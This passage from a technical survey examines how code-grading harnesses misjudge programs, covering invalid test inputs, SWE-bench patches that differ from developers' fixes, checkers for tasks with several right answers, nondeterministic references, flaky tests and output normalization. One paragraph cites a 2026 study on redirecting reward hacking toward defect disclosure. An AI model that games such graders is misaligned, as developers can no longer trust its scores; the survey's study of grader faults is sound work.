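These gains are small, given that a third of the replaced tests were invalid. The comparison also favours CodeContests+, because Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on problems selected because its tests had accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. One likely reason for the small effect is that a completely broken problem mostly wastes computing time. If the tests reject every rollout, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

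A later experiment found no benefit from the validated tests. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 CodeContests+ problems with different sets of tests. The model scored 65.41 on LiveCodeBench with the CodeContests+ tests and 65.75 with tests that a model had written directly, although Zhang and colleagues say that such tests frequently break the problems' input rules. With tests designed to catch nearly correct programs, the score rose to 67.84. The pipeline that produced those tests also used validators, so the result doesn't show that validity is unimportant, but catching more wrong programs seems to have helped more than removing invalid inputs.

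### When a patch differs from the developers' own

Software projects usually have much vaguer task descriptions than programming contests. *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in Python projects. As in the datasets for training coding agents, tests decide whether a patch (a change to the project's code) is accepted, but the benchmark runs only some of the project's tests. The study compared each of 877 passing patches from three tools with the project developers' own patch.

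PatchDiff is a tool that finds differences in behaviour between two patches. It runs the project's existing tests and records the chain of function calls from each test to the code that either patch changed. The first function in each chain that isn't part of a test becomes a target, because developers who test a function directly usually have expectations about what it should do. PatchDiff then selects up to ten targets with the shortest chains.

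For each target, PatchDiff gives GPT-4o-mini both patches, the surrounding code and an example chain for each patch, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model gets two attempts to repair tests that fail with both. PatchDiff then runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps only those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

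PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 to be definitely wrong and four to be correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51 because the problem report didn't settle the point on which the patches differed. Two of the four correct patches differed from the developers' version only on invalid inputs. In this sample, open cases were a much bigger problem than invalid inputs.

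In one open case, a bug report for the plotting library Matplotlib described an error when saving certain figures to a file. The generated patch set the figure's canvas, the object it is drawn on, to `None` after loading, whereas the developers' patch kept the canvas accessible. The report did not specify which behavior was correct.

Sometimes the existing code shows how a program should behave in a case the bug report doesn't mention. In SymPy, a mathematics library, creating a point with real coordinates wrongly raised an error about imaginary ones when automatic evaluation was off. The generated patch skipped the check in that mode, so points with imaginary coordinates no longer raised an error. The bug report was only about real coordinates, and there was no reason to stop rejecting imaginary ones, as SymPy had done before. Half of the 22 wrong patches broke existing behaviour in this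 way.

The programming language can also settle a case the task leaves open. Another SymPy task was to print a comma before the closing bracket of a tuple, because Python needs one to recognise a tuple with a single element. One patch added the comma to every tuple, and the other only to tuples that weren't empty. The first patch prints an empty tuple as `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. An empty tuple is a valid input, so this output is wrong even if the task doesn't mention that case.

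Scores depend heavily on how a benchmark treats open cases. If every patch that behaved differently from the reference counted as wrong, the three tools' scores would fall by 17.3 percentage points on average. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that patches that are certainly wrong inflated the scores by about 6.4 points. They extrapolated from the 22 wrong patches and added 23 that failed other tests in the project but for which PatchDiff found no difference. Their estimate is probably too low because it counts none of the undecided patches as wrong.

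### Dropping, accepting or specifying

A harness can deal with an unsettled input by dropping it, by accepting any output, or by having someone write the reference's behaviour into the task. Dropping is clearly right for an input the task excludes, but it requires a validator, and one that is too strict will also remove unusual valid inputs on which wrong candidates would have failed.

Dropping invalid inputs can also make a test suite look slightly worse, because some wrong programs fail only on those inputs. Shi and colleagues call this a masking effect. When they removed the invalid tests from CodeContests+ on problems with special checkers, the share of wrong submissions rejected fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. The lost rejections were luck, since a program doesn't have to handle invalid inputs correctly.

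Dropping a valid input does more harm than dropping an invalid one, because the harness also stops testing the parts of the output that the task does specify. In the word-counting task, when words tie at the cutoff, the task doesn't specify which of them to choose. A harness that dropped every text with such a tie would lose most short inputs, including many that could expose a candidate's counting errors.

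If the harness accepts any output instead, it can at least check that the candidate finishes without crashing. This makes sense for the Matplotlib figure, where loading should work whatever happens to the canvas. But the harness would also accept a patch that replaced the canvas with the number 7. To prevent that, someone has to decide which outputs are reasonable and write a checker for them. Accepting any output is pointless for excluded inputs, because even a crash is acceptable there and no result would count as a failure.

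Stating the expected behaviour in the task is the only policy that gives the candidate a fair chance to match the reference. Liu and colleagues wrote their input conditions for HumanEval as assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, which developers can also add to the prompt to specify which inputs are valid. A sentence such as "list tied words alphabetically" can specify the required output.

However, adding the reference's behaviour to the task description changes the task. Old scores are no longer comparable with new ones, and mentioning an unusual case reveals that it exists, when noticing it may have been the hard part. Someone also has to check that the behaviour is sensible before making it a requirement. Otherwise, if the reference has a bug that makes it print `(,)` for an empty tuple, correct solutions would have to print that too.

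It is also hard to list every open case in advance. PatchDiff found its differences by comparing particular patches, and a new patch may differ on a point that nobody considered. Specifying the behaviour therefore works best for short functions, where a person can list most of the unusual inputs. In a large project, specifying the choices that matter to users and accepting any reasonable behaviour for the rest is more practical. If nobody can tell whether an input is valid, dropping it is usually safest, since keeping it could penalise the same correct behaviour on every rollout.

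## Tasks with several right answers

Some task descriptions deliberately allow several answers, such as any valid schedule or any shortest route, and a correct program may return whichever one it finds first. The specification S is then a relation rather than a function, because S(x, y) can hold for several outputs y with the same input x. The reference program returns only one of these outputs, so a harness that compares outputs marks the other correct ones as wrong.

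### A graph with five right orders

Suppose there are four jobs, A, B, C and D. A has to come before C, and B has to come before both C and D. A topological sort of these jobs has five right answers: A B C D, A B D C, B A C D, B A D C and B D A C.

The two standard algorithms give different outputs for this graph, and both are right. Their outputs also differed for the earlier graph, but that graph had a cycle, so neither could be right. The algorithm that repeatedly removes a node with no incoming edges outputs A B C D if it takes such nodes in the order it found them. The depth-first algorithm starts at A, reaches C, and puts C and then A at the front of its list. It then starts at B, reaches D, and puts D and then B at the front, which gives B D A C.

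A harness that stored A B C D would reject the other four right orders. In effect, it would test which algorithm the candidate uses. A candidate that uses the reference's algorithm and reads the nodes in the same order will pass every test, and one that uses the other algorithm will fail most of them. If a correct program were instead equally likely to print any of the five orders, its chance of passing ten tests like this one would be (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

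Storing all the right answers would work for this graph, but not for much larger ones. Two separate chains of ten jobs each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways.

### Writing the checker

The usual fix is a checker, which reads the input and the candidate's output and tests whether the output has the properties the task requires. A topological order must contain every node exactly once, and every edge must point forwards. The checker works as follows for the output B D A C.

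1. Split the output into names: B, D, A, C.
2. Sort the names and compare them with the sorted list of nodes. Both are A, B, C, D, so continue. If they differed, reject.
3. Record each node's position: B is 1, D is 2, A is 3 and C is 4.
4. For each edge, reject unless the first node has the lower position. A→C gives 3 < 4, B→C gives 1 < 4, and B→D gives 1 < 2.
5. Accept, because no edge failed.

The output A C B D fails at step 4 because B is in position 3 and C is in position 2. Step 2 is easy to forget because the problem seems to be only about edges. Without it, the checker would accept A B C D D, in which every edge still points forwards.

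This checker doesn't use a reference program, so a bug in a reference program can't affect the verdict. But if the task allows cycles and asks the program to print −1 when no order exists, the checker can't confirm a −1 from the output alone. The simplest solution is to check whether the reference program found an order.

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) shows a Codeforces problem with several right answers. The program must choose four sticks from a list to form an isosceles trapezoid, or print −1 if that is impossible. When a candidate prints four lengths, the checker can confirm that the list contains those sticks, that two of them are equal and can be the legs, and that the other two differ by less than twice the length of a leg. When a candidate prints −1, the checker has to rely on the reference. If the reference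 prints −1 and the candidate prints four lengths that work, the reference has a bug.

### Optimization tasks

A right answer to an optimization task has to be valid and as good as possible, so the checker must test both. Suppose the task is to find the largest set of jobs in the same graph with no edge between any two of them. Three sets reach the maximum size of 2: A and B, A and D, and C and D.

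| Candidate's output | Is the set valid? | Does it have 2 jobs? | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| B | Yes | No | Reject |
| B, C | No, because of B→C | Yes | Reject |
| A, B, D | No, because of B→D | No, it has 3 | Reject |

A checker that tested only validity would accept the single job B, or even an empty set. One that tested only size would accept B and C.

The reference can still supply the number 2. Finding the largest set in a large graph usually takes far longer than checking a given one, so it makes sense to run a slow, careful reference once and store the size of the set it finds, whichever set that is.

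The reference still has to get the size right. If it wrongly reported 1, a checker that required an equal size would reject all three right answers and accept the single job B. A better checker would flag any valid set larger than the reference's, because such a set proves that the reference is wrong. It would still accept B from a candidate that made the same mistake, but the size is now the only part of the reference's output that can cause a wrong verdict.

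### How many problems need a checker

In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of 34,757 Python problems. They had the model Qwen3-235B read each description and look for signs such as permission to print any solution. The model marked 14.57% of the problems, about 5,060, as needing a checker. Of these, 78.26% allow several answers, and the rest accept decimal numbers within a stated tolerance.

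Problems with several answers therefore make up about 11% of the collection, well below the quarter that *Klear-CodeTest* reports for Codeforces. The collection also draws on other sites, which may explain some of the gap. The model could also have missed problems whose descriptions don't mention that several answers are allowed. In a smaller and more careful count, *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that six of 39 problems from the 2026 contests of USACO, a US programming olympiad, had several valid outputs.

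As a positive control, Zheng and colleagues then compared the reference solutions' outputs exactly with the expected ones. The reference solution failed on 59.01% of the problems that needed a checker, presumably because the expected outputs had come from another program that made different choices. A model that wrote the dataset's own solution to one of these problems would get no reward.

Some of these failures could have other causes, such as an invalid input or a real bug in the solution. Zheng and colleagues later filtered the collection to 26,000 problems, of which 2,800 needed a checker. For 1,200 of those, or 43%, the reference solution failed exact comparison but passed a checker. That is a safer estimate of how often exact comparison rejects a correct solution, though it comes from a different selection of problems.

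### Checkers written by a model

Writing thousands of checkers by hand would take too long, so Zheng and colleagues have a model write them. Each checker is a Python program that reads the input, the reference's output and the candidate's output. It has to accept the reference solution and reject outputs that are empty or known to be wrong. If it fails either test, the model writes another.

During grading, the system first compares the candidate's output with the reference's and runs the checker only if they differ. This saves time and can't cause a false rejection. But if the reference's output is wrong, a candidate with the same wrong output passes because the checker never runs.

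Zheng and colleagues measured the checkers' accuracy on 27 problems from AetherCode, a benchmark of hard contest problems with human-written checkers. They ran the model-written checkers on 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions.

| Model that wrote the checkers | Correct submissions rejected | Incorrect submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.7% | 11.5% |
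| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.7% | 15.8% |

With all four models, the checkers were more often too permissive than too strict. The filter may partly explain this, since an empty output is much easier to reject than one that is nearly right. With only 27 problems, one bad checker could change a figure by almost four percentage points, so the differences between the models don't mean much. These problems are harder than most, and newer models would probably do better.

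### The effect on training

Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of problems. The small set contained the 1,200 problems whose reference solutions had failed exact comparison, and the full set contained all 26,000. They trained on each set once with exact comparison and once with checkers, then tested the models on two versions of LiveCodeBench.

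| Training set | Comparison | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 problems | Exact | 27.24% | 27.94% |
| 1,200 problems | Checkers | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| 26,000 problems | Exact | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| 26,000 problems | Checkers | 38.17% | 36.03% |

On the small set, checkers added 5.91 percentage points on v5 and 4.41 on v6. But this set is close to a worst case for exact comparison, because it contains only problems on which a known correct solution fails that comparison. The model still improved slightly with exact comparison, presumably because some of its programs happened to produce the same answers as the stored outputs.

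The result for the full set is more relevant to ordinary training. Checkers added 0.98 points on v5 and 1.91 on v6. With 279 problems in v5 and 170 in v6, each gain is about three more problems solved, which could easily be chance. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless call the v6 gain disproportionate, since only about a tenth of the problems needed a checker. The full set with exact comparison gave better results than the small set with checkers, so using more problems helped more than using checkers.

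### How checkers go wrong

A checker can be too permissive or too strict, as with one of the problems that Zhou and colleagues reproduce. The task is to print two perpendicular line segments that fit in a box of a given size, have whole-number coordinates, and are each at least K long. For a box 3 wide and 4 high, with K = 1, the sample answer is a segment from (2, 4) to (2, 2) and another from (0, 1) to (1, 1).

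To test for a right angle, a checker can multiply the two horizontal changes, multiply the two vertical changes, and see whether the products add up to zero. Here that gives 0 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 0. If the checker didn't test the lengths, it would accept a "segment" that starts and ends at the same point, because both of its changes are zero. If it required the segments to touch, which the task doesn't, it would reject the sample answer.

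Finding such faults requires outputs whose correct verdicts are known. Zhou and colleagues choose a checker the same way they choose a validator. A model writes three, and AutoCode keeps the one that does best on 40 test cases. Each case contains an input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the reference's output and the verdict the checker should give.

This selection made little difference in their experiment. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, the tests rejected 1.2% of correct submissions with the selection and 1.4% without it, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The set includes problems with one right answer, which reduce the average effect, and GPT-5, which wrote the checkers, may usually have got them right the first time. Zhou and colleagues expect selection to help weaker models more. But it can't correct a model's misreading of the task, because the same model writes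 the checkers and decides the right verdicts.

*Klear-CodeTest* revises a single checker instead of choosing among several. A model writes the checker, then a second model call reviews it against the problem description and corrects any faults. *Klear-CodeTest* counts a checker as valid if it passes more than 95 of 100 generated test cases. On 700 problems that needed a checker, the review raised the number of valid ones from 334 to 426. The paper reports this as a 27.5% improvement, which is relative to the original 334. The share of problems with a valid checker rose from 48% to 61%.

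Most of the corrections made the validity tests stricter or the tolerances more reasonable. It isn't clear how well the 100 cases measure this, because *Klear-CodeTest* doesn't report how many contained wrong outputs. If all the outputs were correct, a checker that accepted everything would count as valid.

### Searching for outputs that a checker misjudges

CodeHacker tests checkers much as it tests validators. A model reads the checker's code and looks for a wrong output that the checker accepts or a right one that it rejects. Each time the model finds one, it rewrites the checker. The search ends after several failed attempts in a row.

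A model may wrongly label an unusual answer as correct, and changing the checker to accept that answer would introduce a bug. Shi and colleagues therefore use very small inputs, make the model work out the answer step by step, and have a separate model check the result. Experts still write the hardest checkers, such as one that decides whether two graphs have the same structure.

One weak checker was for a problem about phone numbers. The program must split a string of digits into groups of two or three, separated by hyphens, so 123456 could become 12-34-56 or 123-456. The checker removed all spaces from the output, split it at the hyphens, tested the length of each group and compared the joined digits with the original number. It would wrongly accept "12-34-56-" because its split function ignores a hyphen at the end, and "1 2-34-56" because it had already deleted the space.

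The repaired checker rejects both, but it may now be too strict. It rejects any space, even one at the end of the line, which many contest sites ignore.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of these repairs on 1,000 problems that needed checkers, after removing the invalid inputs. The repairs raised the share of correct submissions accepted from 95.50% to 96.62%, and the share of wrong submissions rejected from 82.08% to 84.04%. Adding new inputs designed to break particular programs then raised the share of wrong submissions rejected to 96.05%. On these problems, far more wrong programs had passed because of weak inputs than because of weak checkers.

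Another way to look for faults is to have two different models write the checker. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) did this for nine hard LiveCodeBench problems whose checkers rejected valid answers or whose test data was wrong. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 each wrote new judging rules from the problem descriptions, without seeing any submitted solutions. The two sets of rules never genuinely disagreed across 424 disputed attempts. This is encouraging, but nine problems is a small sample, and two models can misread a problem in the same way, as the repeat of the missile experiment showed.

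### Leaving these problems out

Developers can avoid faulty checkers by dropping every problem that needs a checker. Yang and colleagues did this in TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems that measures how well models write test inputs. They also ran ten correct human solutions to each remaining problem and required identical outputs. This is reasonable for their purpose, because a program whose output differs from the shared output must be wrong. But the benchmark can't measure how well models test programs for problems with several right answers.

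Some developers have made the same choice for training data. To avoid penalising correct programs, the dataset described in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) leaves out problems with several solutions and interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge. This and other filters left 8,520 problems.

A filter can also remove such problems without anyone identifying them. *Magistral* (2025) describes a pipeline in which the developers ran every available solution on all the tests and discarded tests on which too few solutions agreed. If enough solutions agreed but none matched the expected output, the developers replaced the expected output with the most common one. Suppose that eight of ten solutions to the four-job problem print A B C D and two print B D A C. If 80% counts as enough agreement, the filter keeps the test, and the harness will reject any candidate that prints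 B D A C.

The tests that remain after filtering may also be too easy. All correct programs agree on a graph such as A→B→C→D, which has only one right order, so a filter based on agreement keeps it. The filter is more likely to discard graphs that contain a job with no edges, since that job can go anywhere. A candidate that omits such jobs from its output could then pass every remaining test.

Dropping these problems mostly removes tasks in which the program must construct something, such as a schedule, a route or an arrangement. None of these studies compares dropping them with keeping them and using checkers. The full-set experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the difference, because the model learns nothing from a problem on which exact comparison fails every rollout, so keeping such a problem is much like dropping it. By that measure, the loss is a point or two at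 most. But LiveCodeBench may understate the loss, since at least a few of its checkers reject valid alternatives.

Adding a rule to the task, such as one for tied words, can make the problem harder. If the task asked for the alphabetically first order of the jobs, the program would have to find that order instead of any valid one.

The checker for topological sorting takes only a few lines, while one that has to compare the structure of two graphs may be harder to write than the solution. For a large training set, a reasonable rule is to keep a problem only if its checker accepts several correct solutions that print different outputs and rejects outputs that are nearly right. For a benchmark, people can often write the checkers by hand. Deng and colleagues recruited experienced competitive programmers to write all six of their checkers, then reran every program in the benchmark and kept only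 those whose scores did not change.

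## Outputs that change from run to run

A program is nondeterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input. When a reference is nondeterministic, the stored output depends on which run the harness recorded. This differs from a task having several right answers, because a program for such a task can still give the same output on every run. The two problems are easy to confuse because correct candidates can fail in both cases.

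| | Reference always gives the same output | Reference's output varies |
|---|---|---|
| **One right answer** | Adding up a list of whole numbers | Counting words in two threads that sometimes overwrite each other's totals |
| **Several right answers** | Sorting the four jobs with an algorithm that always prints A B C D | Listing the two most frequent words, with ties left to the order of a Python set |

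At most one of the threaded word counter's totals can be right, so it has a bug that someone has to fix. The job sorter has no bug but still needs a checker, and running it again would never reveal that need. With a checker for the tied words, it doesn't matter that the reference's choice varies from run to run.

*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) describes a benchmark about values in running code. The benchmark excludes strings that contain memory addresses, timestamps or random identifiers, which vary between runs. It also excludes assertions such as `x > 10`, which many values satisfy.

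### Where the variation comes from

Python arranges the elements of a set by hash, a number it computes from each element. For strings, the hash depends on a random seed that Python picks at startup, according to the documentation of mod_wsgi, a tool for running Python on web servers. The order of the same set of words can therefore change each time the program starts.

Generated code can also draw a random number where it should calculate a weighted average. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) shows part of a generated program that predicts which of two actions a person will choose. The program allows for a small probability, epsilon, that the person picks at random. It draws a random number and, if the number is below epsilon, replaces its prediction with 0.5 for each action. Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and the program otherwise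 predicts the first action with probability 0.8. The correct overall probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, but the program returns 0.8 on about nine runs in ten and 0.5 on the rest.

Output that depends on the clock can stay the same for many runs before it changes. A function that calculates someone's age gives the same answer until their next birthday. Two servers set to different time zones can also return different dates at the same moment.

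With threads, the result can depend on timing. If two threads both read a count of 5, add 1 and write back 6, one word goes uncounted. This happens only when the operating system switches between them at the wrong moment, so the program may run correctly thousands of times before it fails.

Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in parallel, and if the order of the additions varies, rounding can change the total slightly. Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 generated GPU programs that another system had accepted and found 126 whose outputs varied between runs (*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*).

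### Fixing the seed, the clock and the network

A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) compared generated programs with reference programs, all of which began by drawing random weights. At first they didn't reset the seed before building each program, so a generated program and its reference had different weights, and three correct generated programs appeared to have errors of 140%. Resetting the seed fixed the problem.

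Using the same seed works only if both programs draw the same numbers in the same order. Suppose the task is to pick a random point in a square, and the seeded generator produces 0.3 and then 0.8. A reference that draws the horizontal position first returns (0.3, 0.8), while a candidate that draws the vertical position first returns (0.8, 0.3). Both are correct, but the harness would fail the candidate. It is safer to draw weights once and give both programs the same copy, but this isn't possible when drawing the numbers is the task itself.

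Fixing Python's hash seed makes the order of a set repeatable, but that order is still arbitrary. In the word-counting task, a candidate that lists tied words alphabetically might match an unseeded reference on some runs. With a fixed seed, it either always matches or always fails, so seeding without a checker can make an occasional false rejection permanent.

Even a seed written into the code can change between runs. Johnny Dude (2018), a user of Python's bug tracker, reported that seeding the random number generator with the pair `("a", 1)` gave different numbers in each new process. Python hashed the pair to get the seed, and the hash of a string changes each time Python starts.

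A harness can also replace the clock with a function that always returns the same time. This doesn't work for programs that get the time elsewhere, for example from the date on a newly created file. It can even break correct programs, since one that waits for the clock to advance two seconds will wait forever.

For tests that use the network, the system in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) records every web request and response while the reference patch runs, then replays them during training. If a candidate requests the same information in a different way, there is no recorded response to replay. The system then reports an error and excludes the task instead of marking the candidate wrong.

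Freezing software packages can cause false rejections in the same way. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested an offline setup that supplied only the packages needed by the reference patch, using 11 tasks chosen because the reference changes those packages. The reference passed on all 11, but six failed out of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted. All six passed once their own packages were available.

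### Running the reference against itself

The simplest way to find an unstable reference is to run it several times and compare the results. The number of runs matters a great deal. If a particular output occurs 5% of the time, the probability that 20 runs all miss it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The table shows the probability that every run agrees when a program has two possible outputs. It takes 59 runs to bring that probability below 5%.

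| How often the rarer output occurs | 3 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

Benchmark makers rerun tests a small number of times to find flaky ones, which both pass and fail on the same code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes running a test suite three times and excluding the flaky tests. For *SWE-sweep* (2026), the developers ran the hidden tests ten times with the reference fix and dropped a task if any test failed in any run. A test that fails 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing all ten runs.

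Even with 20 runs per patch, PatchDiff can report a difference that doesn't exist. This happens when a test that fails randomly passes every run with one patch and fails at least once with the other. If the test fails 5% of the time with either patch, the probability of this is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or 46%.

Retries make flaky tests harder to catch if one pass is enough. Prime Intellect, a company that publishes training environments, requires the reference fix to pass and allows "10× retries", which Ding and colleagues describe as retrying failed runs. The company lists flaky tests among those it removes at this stage, but a test that fails half the time has a 99.9% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

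The runs also have to differ in whatever causes the instability. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. The paper defines a deterministic program as one whose output is identical on every independent run, and the system tests this by running each program twice to save computing time. But both runs happen in the same Python process, so they share a hash seed. A function that turns a set of words into a list would pass, but might return the list in a different order in a later process. The system removes many other causes by banning modules for random numbers, clocks and threads, but it still allows sets.

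Running a program more times doesn't show how its output depends on conditions that stay the same in every run. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) ran each test 10,000 times per release, but warns that it may have missed tests whose results depend on test order, timing or the machine, because it didn't deliberately vary these.

### Collecting every output the reference gives

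If a reference varies but is always right, the harness could run it several times and accept any output that appeared. This works when only a few outputs are possible. In Bentley's 29-word text, four words tie for second place. If each is equally likely, 20 runs will produce all four about 99% of the time.

For k = 10, however, the last five words can be any five of the 18 that occur once, which gives 8,568 combinations, ignoring order. Nearly every correct candidate would return a list that the harness had not recorded.

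The Good–Turing estimate shows how likely the next run is to produce a new output. It divides the number of outputs seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 3 outputs appeared once each in 20 runs, the estimate is 15%. If all 20 runs gave different outputs, the estimate is 100%, and the collection of outputs is useless.

The estimate covers only outputs that the reference can produce, so it misses the job sorter's other four orders. Collecting outputs also works only if the reference is never wrong. If the threaded word counter loses a word on one of its runs, the harness will accept the wrong total from then on.

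### Programs that are meant to be random

Some tasks require random output, such as simulating a coin toss or drawing from a probability distribution. No single toss is right or wrong, so the harness has to measure how often each result occurs. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) points out that checking only that such a program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape does not test its probabilities.

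Suppose a program should return heads half the time, but a faulty candidate returns heads 60% of the time. The harness runs the candidate repeatedly and accepts it if the number of heads is within some range.

| Tosses | Heads accepted | Correct program rejected | Faulty program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45–55 | 27% | 18% |
| 100 | 40–60 | 3.5% | 54% |
| 100 | 35–65 | 0.2% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 450–550 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

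With 100 tosses, a wider range reduces false rejections but lets more faulty programs through, and reducing both requires more tosses. When a harness runs many tests, each test needs a very low false rejection rate. At 3.5% per test, a correct program would pass 100 independent tests only about 3% of the time.

Often nobody knows the right probabilities, so the harness has to estimate them from the reference program. *Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* (Yousuf and Sofi, 2026) does this for quantum programs, whose outputs vary both by nature and because of hardware errors.

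1. Run the reference eight times, with many measurements per run, and pool the results.
2. Simulate thousands of pairs of samples from the pooled frequencies, one the size of the pool and one the size of a single run. Measure how far apart each pair is. Any difference is due to chance.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false rejection, α, and set the threshold so that only that share of the pairs exceeds it.
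4. Run the candidate once, and reject it if its results are further from the pool than the threshold.

They measure the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. If the candidate is correct and the samples are large, the quantity

8 ln 2 × D / (1/n_ref + 1/n_test)

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. Here n_ref and n_test are the numbers of measurements from the reference and the candidate, and d is the number of possible outputs.

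This formula shows why one threshold can't suit every program. With 1,000 measurements per run and α = 0.001, the threshold for D is about 0.003 for a program with four possible outputs and 0.012 for one with 32. In simulations with that α, Yousuf and Sofi's method rejected 0.11% of 9,000 correct runs, while fixed thresholds rejected 36% to 74%. It also rejected 93.8% of programs they deliberately changed to give wrong results. The false rejection rate was reliable with at least 16 measurements per observed output, but not with fewer than 8.

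Comparing frequencies can miss outputs that are predictable when they should be random. A die that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and then repeats has perfect frequencies, but anyone could predict the next roll. The method can also reject correct programs when a task allows several answers but doesn't require a random choice among them. A job sorter that always prints A B C D is correct, even if the reference prints each of the five valid orders equally often.

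### How often tests are unstable

The share of tasks with unstable results varies between collections. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* ran each reference patch three times with different random seeds and test orders, and kept a task only if the results were identical. This check removed 6.8% of the tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench, two sources of training tasks for coding agents. Most of the 166 tasks removed from SWE-Gym depended on set order, hash seeds or time zones. A little instability remained in tests that depend on the order in which the computer lists files.

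Ding and colleagues found much less inconsistency on SWE-bench Verified. They reran 1,929 evaluations from the archive of a self-improving coding agent, three times each, and only two gave inconsistent verdicts, both on the same one of the 200 tasks. People had already screened this benchmark's tasks, which probably explains some of the gap, and deliberately changing the seeds and test order probably explains more.

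Flaky tests may become more common as agents write more tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that a program that looks for risky patterns flagged agents' tests about 1.4 times as often as people's. This is weak evidence, because the code often doesn't show whether a test is flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) found that the test code and log were enough to identify the cause of only 42% of 86 flaky tests.

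In the study by Ding and colleagues, changes in the environment affected more verdicts than instability between runs did. In 23 evaluations (1.2%), every rerun gave the same verdict, but it differed from the archived one. Nine of these differences involved tests that needed a web page the offline reruns couldn't reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The other seven differences had no known cause and disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the software images changed another 16 verdicts, though the archive's best agent stayed the same.

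Repeating a run on the same machine can't expose such changes, so the harness should rerun the reference program whenever its environment may have changed. Yousuf and Sofi run their reference twice before each batch of tests and recalibrate if the results have shifted. Over 26 hours on an IBM quantum computer, this reduced false rejections caused by hardware changes from 27.4% to 1.8%.

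## Normalizing outputs before comparing them

When a task has one right answer but several ways of writing it, a harness can rewrite both outputs in one fixed form, the canonical form, and compare the results. This is usually less work than writing a checker, because the harness never has to decide whether an answer is right. Let n be the function that rewrites an output. It works if, for any two outputs y and y′,

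n(y) = n(y′) exactly when the task counts y and y′ as the same.

The candidate then passes on an input x when n(c(x)) = n(r(x)).

Suppose the task is to list the prime factors of 12 in any order. The reference prints 2, 2, 3 and a candidate prints 3, 2, 2. If the harness compared the lists without normalizing them, it would reject a right answer. This is under-normalization, which leaves a difference that doesn't matter for the task. If the harness turned each list into a set, it would drop the second 2 and accept a candidate that printed 2, 3, the prime factors of 6. This is over-normalization, which erases a difference that matters. Sorting the lists avoids both errors.

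### A sorted list compared as a set

A function written by ChatGPT is a good test of a comparator. It should return the sorted common elements of two lists, but at the end it converts its result to a set and back, and a set has no guaranteed order. The function still gets the right answers to three of the HumanEval tests that Liu and colleagues show, which are `[]`, `[2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`.

It does so because of how Python stores sets. Standard Python starts a set with eight slots and puts each small whole number in the slot matching its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4, so they come out in order. But 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6, which is why the function returned 8, 1, 6 on the added test. A harness that only used numbers from 0 to 7 would never expose the bug, however many inputs it ran.

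A comparator that turned both outputs into sets would accept the function on every input, including that one. This mistake is easy to make because the common elements of two lists naturally form a set, and their order matters only because of the word "sorted" in the task. Sorting both outputs before comparing them would also hide the bug. This task needs no normalization, only inputs for which the function returns the elements in the wrong order.

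### When the usual steps are safe

Most harnesses apply a few standard steps to every task. Each one is safe for some tasks and harmful for others.

| Step | Safe when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse spaces and line breaks into single spaces | The output is a list of words or numbers | The task is to indent code or draw a pattern |
| Ignore letter case | The task accepts both "YES" and "yes" | The task is to capitalize names |
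| Sort the keys of a dictionary | The order of the entries means nothing | The task asks for entries in order of arrival |
| Write 7, 7.0 and 07 the same way | The values are quantities | The values are postcodes, or the task asks for one decimal place |
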